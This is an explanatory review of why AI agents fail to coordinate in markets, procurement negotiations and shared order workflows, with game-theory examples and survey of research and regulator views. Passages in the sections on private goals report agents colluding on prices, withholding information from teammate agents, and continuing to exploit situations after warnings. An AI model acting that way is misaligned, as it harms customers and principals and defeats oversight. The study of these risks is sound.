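# Coordination failures among AI agents in trading, negotiation and shared workflows, and where strategic awareness matters

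## The three settings, and what strategic awareness and coordination failure mean

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps, and today it usually runs on a large language model. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, defines an agent in *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) as a language model with access to outside tools, so that it can run code, use the internet or place trades. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose goal it pursues. A counterpart is any party whose actions affect the agent's result, whether another agent, a person or a program that follows fixed rules.

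An agent that does well on its own can do badly when it works with other agents. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how often it would help if the agent understood its counterparts better. Most of the debate is about markets, negotiations and shared workflows.

### A trading agent in a market

*Agentic Trading*, a survey of the research (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop that an agent follows to manage a portfolio of shares. The agent takes in prices and news, consults a stored record of earlier trades, reasons about what to do and places an order within set limits on risk. The outcome then feeds into the next round. The agent trades with investment funds, market makers (firms that offer to buy and to sell at all times and earn the difference between the two prices) and other people's models, some of which may be copies of the agent itself.

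Traders in a market have both opposed and shared interests. On a single trade, every cent more for the seller is a cent less for the buyer, but all traders need orderly prices and someone willing to trade. They can lose both through correlated behaviour, in which many agents act alike at the same moment and their errors add up instead of cancelling out. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, gives an example from April 2025 in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). A false post on X, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, claimed that President Trump was considering a pause on tariffs, and within minutes the S&P 500 share index swung from 4.7% down to 3.4% up. The AFM blames synchronised reactions by trading models, but people were reading the same post, and the episode alone doesn't establish whether people or models moved first.

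Professional firms gave agents little freedom to trade in 2026. ESMA and national regulators surveyed 728 firms in the third quarter of 2025 and recorded 836 uses of AI, of which ten were algorithmic trading and three were high-frequency trading. Agents were involved in 17% of the uses, mostly for internal work, and only 5% of all uses were highly autonomous. The sample leans towards small firms, and 44% of the answers came from Portugal and Malta, so it may well miss the specialised firms that trade most. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March 2026 and found that 5% used AI for autonomous or semi-autonomous recommendations or trades, according to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI*. The AFM wrote in April that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread", while machine learning inside trading algorithms is. In November, professional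 traders still called agentic traders "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*).

Private investors moved faster. The US broker Robinhood (2026) announced on 27 May that customers could let their own AI agents trade, with spending controls, limited account access and a way to disable an agent at once. An agent can run a strategy with a set sum in a dedicated account, and nobody has to approve each trade. The Information reported that by early July customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts, or about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers, and that most of the account holders were experimenting. On 29 September the broker introduced agents of its own. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) described them as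 available to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models. If many customers take up the offer, a large number of traders will be running on the models of two companies. The US chief executive of Moomoo, another broker and an interested party, estimated in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute some 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year.

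There is plenty of research on trading agents, but much of it may reveal little about how they deal with counterparts. Xia and colleagues found 80 studies that tested an agent's trades in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading. A backtest replays past prices, which do not react to the agent's orders, so an agent can do well in one without ever dealing with a counterpart.

### A purchasing agent and a supplier

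Suppose a manufacturer's agent has to buy cardboard cartons. The manufacturer will pay at most €1.00 a carton, and the supplier will accept no less than €0.80. These are their reservation values, the worst terms each will accept. Any price in between is better for both than no deal, so both want to agree, but the manufacturer wants a lower price and the supplier wants a higher one. Negotiating other terms as well can make both better off. For example, if the supplier badly needs cash and the manufacturer has plenty, both benefit if the manufacturer pays early in return for a lower price.

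Neither side knows the other's reservation value, and the purchasing agent may not know whether it is dealing with a salesperson, the supplier's own agent, or a program that lowers its price by a fixed step each round. Waiting for a lower price is a good tactic against the program, but it may lead a salesperson to end the negotiation.

Many more buyers are open to AI negotiating agents than use them. When the research firm Foundry surveyed 240 senior procurement leaders in January and February 2026, 82% were open to AI agents negotiating purchases for them and 6% already had agents doing so. The figures come from Jain (2026), *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling*, a post on the blog of Zycus, the software vendor that sponsored the survey. The consultancy BCG reported similar caution in *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, based on a 2026 survey of more than 200 technology buyers.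 It distinguished agents that only recommend, agents that need a person's approval for significant decisions, and agents that decide and act alone within set boundaries. A clear majority of companies kept a human in control, and 71% of respondents named trust in autonomous decisions as a barrier. Respondents reported gains in speed more often than stronger negotiation results. The Hackett Group, another consultancy, looked at AI of every kind in procurement and found 43% of organisations actively pursuing deployment and 12% with it in place on a large scale.

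A few large companies are well ahead of these averages, though the claims are hard to check. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale but gives no volumes. According to *How Enterprise Procurement Leaders Are Putting AI to Work* by Pactum, which sells the agents, Honeywell has applied autonomous negotiation to more than $500 million of spending. That total doesn't show how many of the suppliers also used agents, so it can't be used to judge how agents perform against each other.

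### Sales, stock and finance agents on one order

A customer orders 500 pumps. The sales agent agrees a price and a delivery date, the stock agent reserves the pumps, and the finance agent checks the customer's credit and sends the invoice. A hand-off is any point where one agent passes a task, a result or information to another. Each agent's counterparts are the other agents, the employees who step in when something looks odd, and the older rule-based systems that hold the stock list and the accounts.

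All three agents have the same principal, but their goals may still conflict. This happens if the company judges its sales agent by orders won, its stock agent by low inventory and its finance agent by unpaid bills. Even with a single goal, the order can go wrong. Suppose the sales agent promises Friday delivery based on a stock count that is ten minutes old, and another order has since claimed half the pumps. The stock agent ships the 250 that remain. The finance agent waits, because its rule is to invoice only complete shipments. The customer is annoyed and the company hasn't been paid, even though every agent followed its instructions.

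It is much less clear how common such arrangements are than it is for trading or purchasing. A survey of supply chain leaders by the research firm Gartner (2026) found that high-performing organisations had adopted agentic AI significantly more than the rest in procurement, production, logistics and warehousing, but adoption in each function does not show how often agents from different functions handle the same order. Nearly half of the respondents in BCG's interviews had trouble connecting AI to older business systems, and one integrator described a 12-month project that tested each component in isolation before joining them into a single system. All three agents in the pump order would pass such tests of individual components.

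### Strategic awareness

Strategic awareness has three steps: recognising who the counterparts are, predicting how they will act and respond, and choosing an action accordingly. (Some writing on AI risk uses the term more broadly, for a system's understanding of its place in the world.) The first two steps produce a counterpart model, which is the agent's beliefs about what a counterpart wants, knows and will do. An agent with an excellent counterpart model can still fail at the third step.

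One private investor in the Hindustan Times article uses an agent that roughly follows the steps. It searches options trading data for big, aggressive orders that probably come from institutions (recognise), forecasts that the price will keep moving the same way (predict), and buys alongside them (act). The strategy seems to lack the "and respond" part of the definition. If thousands of similar agents chase the same orders, the price will have moved before most of them arrive, and an institution that notices the pattern can place orders to bait them. Professionals already adjust to one another. The AFM warns that where a few firms dominate trading, they can more easily signal who they are, and others can then adapt their strategies to specific counterparties.

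### What counts as a coordination failure

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for all the parties, or for their common principal, than one they could have reached by fitting their actions together. To call an outcome a coordination failure, one therefore has to identify something specific the parties could have done instead. In the pump order, for example, the three agents could have checked the reservation before promising a date.

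Coordination failure is different from plain incompetence. An agent that misplaces a decimal point in a price would have made that mistake whatever the other agents did. A useful test for coordination failure is whether each agent's behaviour would have been fine had the others acted differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that meets this test. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old at the time, as drivers. One learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it. Another model described each traffic scene to both drivers. Without the fine-tuning, the pair failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), and with it they failed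 in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Because the researchers trained the clash in on purpose, the results show that competent agents can fail together but don't measure how often they do.

With strategic awareness, a driver could recognise the other's convention and switch sides. But if both drivers did this, they would block the road again, with their sides reversed. To avoid that, each also has to predict how the other will respond to recognising its convention.

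Conflict, in the everyday sense of wanting different things, is not a coordination failure either. If the supplier talks the manufacturer up from €0.85 to €0.95 a carton, the supplier gains what the manufacturer loses, and no other price would have been better for both. If they haggle until one walks out, even though both would have accepted €0.90, they have failed to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues, by contrast, reserve "miscoordination" for agents with the same objectives, and use "conflict" for any outcome between agents with mixed motives that could be better for one without being worse for another. Coordination failure in the wider sense covers their miscoordination and much of their conflict, including the failed carton deal.

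Collusion is successful coordination that benefits the agents or their principals and harms outsiders, with or without an explicit agreement. For example, two sellers' agents that both keep prices high are coordinating well, but their customers pay more as a result. Better strategic awareness could therefore make collusion easier, which is one reason not to treat such awareness as good in itself.

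### When awareness changes the right choice

Two manufacturers buy the same steel. Their purchasing agents can join a pooled order, which earns a volume discount, or buy alone. If both agents join, each firm gains 4. If only one joins, its firm gains 0, because the agent has held back its own order for a pool that never forms. A firm whose agent buys alone gains 3 whatever the other agent does.

| The agent's choice | The other joins | The other buys alone |
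|---|---|---|
| Join | 4 | 0 |
| Buy alone | 3 | 3 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other agent joins. Joining then gains 4*p* on average, while buying alone always gains 3, so the agent should join only if *p* is above 3/4. If the other agent has joined in 19 of 20 earlier rounds, joining is worth about 3.8 and the agent should join. If it has joined in 12 of 20, joining is worth 2.4 and buying alone is better. If the counterpart is a rule-based program that cannot pool orders, joining is worth nothing. The payoffs are the same in all three cases, so the right choice depends on the counterpart.

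The example also shows how much an agent gains from recognizing which counterparts will join. Suppose half of all counterparts always join and half never do. An agent that cannot tell them apart faces *p* = 1/2, buys alone every time and gains 3. If it could tell them apart, it would gain 4 with the joiners and 3 with the others, or 3.5 on average. The advantage is greatest, at 0.75, when three quarters of counterparts are joiners, and it falls to zero as the population approaches all joiners or all non-joiners.

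An agent's best response is the action that serves it best given what the others do, and an equilibrium is a set of actions in which each is a best response to the others. This game has two equilibria in which each agent makes a definite choice: both join, or both buy alone. When both buy alone, each agent has correctly predicted the other's choice, yet each firm gains 3 when it could have gained 4. More accurate prediction will not move them out of this equilibrium, but a message might. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same preferences can coordinate by having one announce its action and the rest follow, since nobody has a reason to lie. The same holds for the steel buyers, because an agent that means to buy alone gets 3 whatever the other does and gains nothing by claiming it will join.

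Awareness of the counterpart stops mattering if one number changes. Suppose the steel mill also gives most of the discount to a single firm's order, so that joining alone gains 3.5 instead of 0. Joining is then worth 4*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*) = 3.5 + 0.5*p*, which is more than 3 for every possible *p*. The agent should join regardless of who the counterpart is, so an agent with no such awareness does as well as the most perceptive one.

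Sometimes each agent's best action, whatever the other does, leads to a failure. Suppose that, as before, each agent gains 4 if both join the pool and 0 if it joins alone, but now it gains 5 if it buys alone while the other joins, and 1 if both buy alone. Buying alone is now better by 1 in either case, so both agents do it, and each firm gets 1 instead of 4. This can happen even if each agent understands the other completely. In a single round, a contract that changes the payoffs would help, as would some other way to bind both agents to the pool.

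## Five explanations of why AI agents fail to coordinate

Suppose the two sides negotiating over cardboard cartons break off without a deal, although both would have accepted €0.90. The purchasing agent may have mistaken a salesperson for a program that lowers its price on a fixed schedule, and waited too long. It may have known the supplier was short of cash but not offered to pay early. A false report about the supplier's finances may have led every purchasing agent built on the same model to withdraw. The agent may have bluffed about its price limit, and the supplier may have believed it. Or the purchasing platform may have allowed each side only one offer.

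Researchers and regulators have proposed more general versions of all five explanations. These versions imply different remedies and differ most on what will happen as agents become better strategists.

### Agents misjudge whom they face

An agent often has to coordinate with a partner it has never met, before either can learn the other's habits or agree on a plan. Researchers call this zero-shot coordination. In a 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond and colleagues explain why an agent that does well alone may be bad at it.

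In a purely competitive two-player game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can aim for a strong player without knowing who its opponents will be. Cooperation offers no such guarantee, because there are often many good solutions and agents that choose different ones can fail to coordinate, like the two drivers with clashing conventions. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent can't always declare its convention when it meets a stranger.

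Experience doesn't easily fix this. When two agents are both learning, neither can be sure whether a bad result came from its own action or the other's. Agents that work for different principals may never have trained together. Talking helps, but some decisions leave no time for it, and some information is confidential. The agents also have to mean the same thing by the same words. If the stock agent writes "reserved" after only adding a note to a database, and the sales agent takes the word to mean that the pumps are packed and labelled, talking has made the error harder to spot.

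An agent can also start out with wrong beliefs about a whole class of counterparts. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, argues from a number-guessing game that many advanced models assume people reason less deeply than AI systems do. Such an assumption could do harm in the earlier steel-buying example. Suppose the other buyer is a person with a 90% chance of joining the pooled order, but the agent expects poor reasoning and puts the chance at 60%, below the 75% that makes joining worthwhile. The agent buys alone and its firm gains 3, when joining would have gained 3.6 on average. If the person did join, the other firm gains nothing. After a few such rounds the person may well stop joining, which would make the agent's low estimate accurate.

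Kim suggests studying whether training could correct these beliefs and so reduce coordination failures, but did not test whether the beliefs cause such failures. People may also in fact reason less deeply in a particular game, in which case an agent does better by assuming so.

If misjudgement is the main problem, better strategists should coordinate better. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination between agents with the same goals will tend to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They also suggest that models built from the same base model may reason about one another more easily. The remaining failures should then mostly involve unfamiliar partners that cannot communicate. Developers could prepare agents for these cases by training them with more varied partners, agreeing on standard message formats, and setting conventions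 for when agents cannot send messages.

### Agents know the counterpart but do not use what they know

An agent can describe its counterpart accurately and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce argue that this is the usual case. They simulated car sales and read the agents' written reasoning alongside their offers. They conclude that current models can mostly work out what the other side wants, but can't turn that knowledge into an advantage over several rounds of bargaining. It's often reasonable to assume that a person who can explain what a counterpart wants can also act on it, but the researchers warn against assuming the same of a language model.

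In the carton negotiation, suppose that paying early costs the manufacturer 1 cent a carton and is worth 4 cents to the supplier, and that the purchasing agent knows this. A good negotiator offers to pay early if the supplier cuts the price by, say, 3 cents. If the supplier refuses, the negotiator withdraws the offer and tries something else, such as a longer contract. The kind of agent that Cosentino and colleagues describe offers early payment because the supplier wants it, gets nothing in return, and goes back to haggling around the first price mentioned.

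An agent that concedes something and gets nothing in return hurts its principal, but this isn't necessarily a coordination failure. In both versions, early payment makes the two firms together 3 cents a carton better off. In the first, the manufacturer gains 2 cents and the supplier gains 1. In the second, the supplier gains 4 cents and the manufacturer loses 1. A coordination failure occurs if both agents know about the possible exchange and neither proposes it, or if their separate proposals conflict until the talks break down. Evidence that informed agents don't win better terms is therefore only indirect evidence that pairs of agents miss deals that would help both.

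If this explanation is right, telling agents more about their counterparts will help little, but making them better at planning should help. Cosentino and colleagues recommend stronger models of how a partner will respond, explicit search through possible sequences of offers, and training that rewards the result of a whole negotiation instead of the quality of each reply. They doubt that a better prompt is enough. When they required agents to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer, individual offers looked more sensible, but the final deals were no more efficient.

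Their account leaves the cause somewhat uncertain. An agent might make concessions because it can't plan several moves ahead, or because its training rewarded agreeable answers. A planning tool would help with the first problem but might do little about the second. Training on whole negotiations could help with both.

### Agents are too alike

A group of agents can go badly wrong even though no agent in it makes an unusual mistake. Suppose a share is worth €100 and a thousand agents each estimate its value. Every agent is off by €5 and is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average estimate is typically only about 16 cents off. But if all thousand agents rely on the same misleading news story and are all too high, the average is off by the full €5. Each agent's error is the same size in both cases, so testing any single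 agent would give the same score. Adding another thousand agents that rely on the same story would not reduce the error.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent does into a part that pushes the system towards the truth, such as buying an underpriced share, and everything else. The rest includes sensible responses to news, rules of thumb that usually work, and limits on how much an agent may buy. These responses largely cancel out when they are independent, but not when agents share them.

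The crucial premise is that models become more alike as they become more capable. Ross and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but test neither. Capable models trained on overlapping data may learn to notice the same features, and training models to give answers that people prefer may push them towards the same answers. On their evidence, the resemblance depends more on capability than on which company made the models, so agents in a market might act alike even if they used several companies' best models. Better models might also make smaller errors, so the danger rises only if the errors become alike faster than they shrink.

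Regulators worry about a related problem that can occur without any error. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) considers investment firms that have borrowed to buy the same assets. When prices fall, each firm may have to sell to reduce its debt, and selling may be its safest option. Together their sales push prices down further, and more firms have to sell. The Bank notes that individual firms may not consider how their actions combine. AI could make this worse if firms rely on a few models or data sources, or if their own models converge on similar designs.

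The Bank's concern has since become more specific to AI agents. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the tests will focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs when markets are under stress. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports that in June the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that autonomous agents could cause a "market meltdown". The Bank's 2025 report also said that AI might have the opposite effect, because it might help firms manage their risks, making forced sales less likely, and investment managers might use it to offer clients more varied portfolios.

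Although the explanation comes from finance, Ross and colleagues sketch how it might apply to medical billing. Hospitals' agents could all learn to exploit the same ambiguity in the billing rules, and insurers' agents could all respond by denying more claims, including valid ones. Costs would rise on both sides. Ross and colleagues have no data on whether this happens, and they leave open whether their results hold outside simulated markets.

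On this account, better agents correct prices faster when the information they share is accurate, but when it is false they all go wrong together, and the more capable they are, the more closely their mistakes may match. Strategic awareness offers only partial protection. Suppose an agent realises that a thousand copies of itself are about to sell, and decides to buy at the low price that will follow. If every copy reasons the same way, they all buy. They could avoid this by making part of the decision at random, so that some sell and others don't.

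Ross and colleagues propose ways to make agents less alike, such as training them for varied behaviour or varying their inputs. They also want regulators to test whole populations of models for shared behaviour and perhaps to require firms to disclose which models they use. But firms face a coordination problem of their own, because each has an incentive to choose the most capable model even if all of them would be safer with more variety.

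### Agents serve private goals too well

Competent agents may also fail to coordinate because they understand their situation well and use that understanding against the group. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents pursuing private objectives, meaning those of one agent or principal rather than the whole group, can settle into stable patterns that suit them and harm everyone else. These objectives usually come from people, as when a company judges its sales agent by the number of orders it wins.

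Sellers' agents can keep prices high without agreeing to. In another of Huang and colleagues' scenarios, agents share a limited supply of cheap computing time and can pay a fee to guarantee a place in the queue. Two of them may repeatedly move each other forward while the rest wait or pay more. An agent can also withhold information from the agents it is supposed to help. In the pump order, a sales agent trying to close the sale might leave out the customer's remark about trouble paying. The finance agent would approve the order, and the workflow would seem to run smoothly until the bill went unpaid.

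The high prices and the arrangement in the queue are collusion, but the hidden remark is a coordination failure because it leaves the agents' shared principal worse off. The sales agent may still have good reason to repeat it, because it improves the agent's own record.

Agents that are loyal and deceive no one can still produce a bad result when their principals want different things. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user perfectly, but if every diner had such an assistant, the restaurants would seem full and then stand half empty, and the diners would be worse off too.

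Hammond and colleagues expect greater skill to reduce miscoordination, but warn that it may increase conflict and collusion, where the agents' own objectives work against the desired outcome. The Bank of England says an autonomous trading model could learn that it earns more when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely. It adds that models might collude without their managers intending or noticing it.

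Telling agents to behave may not be enough. Huang and colleagues report that agents sometimes kept exploiting a situation after being warned not to, when doing so still benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented it. The researchers point to stronger measures, such as audits, market rules that make collusion difficult, and payment schemes under which an agent does best by reporting honestly.

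Collusion can be hard to identify, though. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often read high prices and small, gradual price cuts as signs of collusion. Agents that are bad at finding the competitive price can produce the same pattern. Better strategic skills would make colluding agents more dangerous, but might bring the price down if the agents were just bad at finding it.

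### The rules and the division of work are at fault

The same agents may succeed under one set of rules and fail under another. In the pump order, the company could require the stock agent to confirm a reservation before the sales agent promises a date. The sales agent would then not need to know how the stock agent works or how old its figures are. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that designers should generally start with such rules. They want the rules to be specified separately from the agents and to cover who may send messages to whom, who decides what, when agents wait for each other, how the system combines their results, when the work ends, and what happens if something fails.

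They argue that this matters especially for language models, which write to each other in ordinary sentences whose meaning can shift a little at every hand-off without any step looking wrong. Conventional programs exchange data in a fixed format, so a badly formed message causes an obvious error. Huang and colleagues add that competent agents may keep following outdated instructions because nothing in the system prompts them to stop, ask for clarification or call in an arbitrator.

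An auction shows how far good rules can reduce the need for strategic awareness. Suppose several agents want a night of computing time, which is worth €100 to one agent's principal. Each agent submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed this kind of auction in 1961. The table compares what that agent gains by bidding the true value with what it gains by bidding €85 or €115.

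| Highest rival bid | Agent bids €85 | Agent bids €100 | Agent bids €115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €70 | Wins, gains €30 | Wins, gains €30 | Wins, gains €30 |
| €90 | Doesn't win, gains €0 | Wins, gains €10 | Wins, gains €10 |
| €110 | Doesn't win, gains €0 | Doesn't win, gains €0 | Wins, loses €10 |

Bidding €100 is at least as good as the alternatives in every row. To see that this always holds, let *v* be what the item is worth to the agent and *h* the highest rival bid. Only two results are possible:

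- If the agent wins, it pays *h* and gains *v* − *h*.
- If it doesn't win, it gains 0.

The agent's own bid decides which of these happens, but it doesn't affect *h*. Winning is profitable only when *h* is below *v*. A bid of exactly *v* wins in that case and loses when *h* is above *v*, so it always produces the better result. (If *h* equals *v*, the agent gains 0 either way.) Bidding less than *v* never lowers the price, and the agent misses a profitable purchase if *h* falls between its bid and *v*. Bidding more than *v* changes the result only if *h* falls between *v* and the bid, and then the agent pays more than the item is worth.

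This argument holds whether the rivals are people, copies of the agent or programs that bid at random, and however skilled they are. If every agent bids its true value, the computing time also goes to the agent that values it most.

If the winner instead pays its own bid, the agent needs to predict its rivals' bids. It should bid about €71 if the highest rival bid is €70, and about €91 if it is €90. If it expects €70 and bids €71 when a rival has bid €90, the computing time may go to someone who values it less.

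The second-price rule works only if the agent knows what the item is worth to its principal and that value doesn't depend on what the other bidders know. The auctioneer must also be honest, because a fake bid of €99 would make the winner pay €99. The rule also doesn't prevent collusion. If the only serious rival agrees to stay out, the winner pays less and can share the saving with the rival. An agent that ignores the other bidders does fine only if they aren't colluding.

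Most financial markets use a different set of rules, the double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and a trade happens when a buyer offers at least what a seller is asking. Struski and colleagues describe it as a solution to a coordination problem, because each trader knows only what the good is worth to itself, yet the market can reach a price at which the right buyers and sellers trade. However, the standard efficiency argument assumes that the market has reached that price and doesn't explain how. In experiments published in 1962, the economist Vernon Smith showed that human traders could reach it. Struski and colleagues see no reason to assume that AI agents can, and suggest that markets of AI agents might need different rules.

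If the rules are the main problem, redesigning them should help more than making agents better strategists, because good rules would let even simple agents succeed. Capable agents may sometimes work around bad rules. However, designers can only write rules for situations they foresee, and they can't always impose them on other companies' agents.

### Which explanations conflict

Several of these explanations can be true at once. An agent can misjudge one counterpart and fail to use accurate knowledge of another. A trading agent can make the same errors as its rivals and also collude with them. Huang and colleagues attribute coordination failures to both agents' private incentives and missing rules, and see enforced rules as part of the solution to the incentive problem.

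The explanations differ most in what they imply about better strategists. If agents fail because they misjudge their counterparts or don't use what they know, better strategists should do better together. If they fail because they are too alike or pursue private goals, better strategists may make the group, or people outside it, worse off. Hammond and colleagues' expectations suggest that the outcome depends largely on whether the agents want the same thing. The drivers gain nothing from blocking an ambulance, so understanding each other can only help them, whereas sellers can gain from high prices.

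Researchers also disagree about what counts as good strategy. Cosentino and colleagues say an agent that uses its knowledge strategically would push its partner down to the least the partner will accept. Huang and colleagues list much the same behaviour as a risk. Pushing to the limit can also easily cause a coordination failure. If a purchasing agent believes the supplier will accept €0.80 but the true limit is €0.81, a final offer of €0.80 ends the negotiation.

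Some of the remedies also conflict. Common conventions make agents easier to predict, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. But variety keeps agents' errors from adding up, and traders are safer if they don't all sell at once. A system may get both benefits if its agents share a message format but decide independently what to buy or sell.

Which explanation matters most in practice depends on several factual questions. Do agents treat people, copies of themselves and simple programs differently, and are the beliefs behind the difference accurate? Does accurate information about the other side get an agent a better deal, and does it improve the combined result for both sides? As models improve, do their errors become more alike faster than they shrink, and what happens to a market when the information the models share is false? When AI sellers charge high prices, are they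 colluding or failing to find the competitive price?

In shared workflows, it is difficult to test fairly whether replacing the agents or changing the rules affects results more. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that a new design often also gives agents more information, through extra tools or longer records, so nobody can tell whether better coordination or the added information changed the results.

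## Whether agents can tell different counterparts apart

A purchasing agent can learn that a supplier uses a program either from its principal or from the supplier's behavior, such as offers that drop by exactly 2 cents each time. Experiments usually test only one of these cases, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the other.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

Much of the evidence comes from a game that economists have used for three decades to measure how far ahead people think. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average pick wins.

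Level-0 players ignore the others and pick at random, averaging 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22.2. A level-*k* player picks 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which falls below 1 at level 10. If all players reason without limit and expect the same of each other, they all pick 0. This is the game's only equilibrium, and a player who moves away from 0 while the others stay there loses.

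A guess can be too low. In a large crowd of level-1 players the target is 22.2, so a level-2 player wins. A player who picks 0 misses the target by 22.2, twice as much as the crowd. According to Kim, people most often reason at level 1 or 2, so the best guess against people is well above 0. To do well, a player has to judge how deeply the others reason and go just one step further.

### What models guess when told about their opponents

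In October 2025 Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described a model's opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you", and was otherwise identical. Each model answered 50 times per description, for 4,200 answers in total.

Kim counted 21 models that changed their guess depending on how their opponents were described. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Twelve of them usually guessed 0 against any AI. The other nine lowered their guesses only part of the way to 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a median guess of 20 against humans, 9 against other AIs and 7.5 against AIs like itself. Among the seven remaining models, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually guessed 50 and GPT-4.1 nano usually guessed 0, whoever the opponents were.

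Kim's count leaves out two Gemini 2.0 models that also guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans. Kim excluded them because their median guesses rose again against AIs "like you", in one case only from 10 to 10.5. Without that exclusion, 23 of the 28 models treated humans and AIs differently.

The difference probably has more to do with what the models expect of their opponents than with trouble doing the calculation. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested eight models on this game and two others, and told them how many steps ahead their opponent was thinking. Most of the models chose the best response even when the opponent was thinking quite a few steps ahead. Their mistakes in the guessing game were largely arithmetic, and often disappeared when the accepted margin of error was widened from 5% to 10%. Without information about the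 opponent's reasoning, the models formed different expectations of people and of AI opponents.

### Whether the guesses were any good

In Kim's experiment, the models' opponents existed only as a phrase in the prompt, so there was no group average and no winner. However, Kim published each model's average guess, which makes it possible to work out what would have happened if one copy of every model had entered the same game.

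Against "other AI models", the average guesses range from 0 for OpenAI's o1 to 46.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their overall average is about 8.6, so the target, two thirds of that, is about 5.8. Any guess above 0 and below 11.5 would have come closer than the 0 that 12 models usually guess. If each model had guessed its own average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with 5.25, but Kim doesn't place it among the 12 models said to show "strategic mastery".

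This imaginary field may be unfair to the 12, because a few old models raise the target. The target falls to about 3.3 with only the 21 models that met Kim's criteria, and to about 1 with only the 12, which makes a guess of 0 nearly right. So these models' guesses fit opponents as advanced as themselves, but the models made the same guesses when the description covered every other AI. Kim's methods section gives that description as "other AI models", while the results section quotes it as "advanced AI models", and a model told "advanced" had a better reason to guess 0. Against older agents, 0 would have been a poor choice. Lu, in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, had several types of agent play the game and found that they reasoned at between level 0 and level 1.

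The models' guesses against people look more sensible. If people average between 22 and 33, the target is between about 15 and 22, and the models' median guess of 20 falls within that range. Kim worries that models hold "strong priors about human inferiority" and may discount what people contribute. In this game, at least, the models are right to expect people to stop after a step or two of reasoning, and they make a larger error in what they expect of other AIs.

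Kim's prompt also leaves out how many people or models are playing. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If they pick 10 and 40, the average is 25 and the target is 16.7, which is closer to 10. Picking 0 therefore cannot lose, whoever the opponent is, and guessing 20 against a single human would be a mistake. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models guessed closer to 0 than people did, yet failed to exploit the fact that the lower number wins in the two-player game.

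### What Kim calls self-awareness

Kim calls the change in guesses "self-awareness", defined as adjusting one's strategy to the type of opponent, and makes no claim about consciousness. Even with that definition, the term is a strong one, because a model that associates AI with deeper reasoning can guess lower against AIs than against humans without any concept of itself.

Only the change from "other AI models" to "AI models like you" concerns the self, and its effect is small. Across the 21 models, the median guess fell by 1.15 points on average, and for 13 of them it didn't fall at all. Kim points out that 12 of these 13 medians were already 0, so they couldn't fall, and that the models' mean guesses mostly did fall slightly.

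The phrase "like you" may also make a model think of capable AI in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pushback or misuse a tool. Their predictions had almost no relation to what they did (a correlation of 0.04). Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. These evaluations were not strategic games, so the results don't refute Kim's interpretation, but they suggest a simpler one.

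Kim's test measures whether a description of the opponents changes a model's answer. It doesn't measure whether the model could identify those opponents without the description or would adjust if they reacted. Kim acknowledges that different wording might have produced different results.

### Description versus track record

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, compared telling LLMs about an opponent with having them work out what it was like. They designed four games in which a player's move shows its level of reasoning, because each level leads to a different move. In one game, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive that amount. A player also earns a bonus of 24 points for requesting exactly 2 fewer than the other, or 8 points for exactly 1 fewer. A level-0 player requests 70, so a level-1 player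 requests 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

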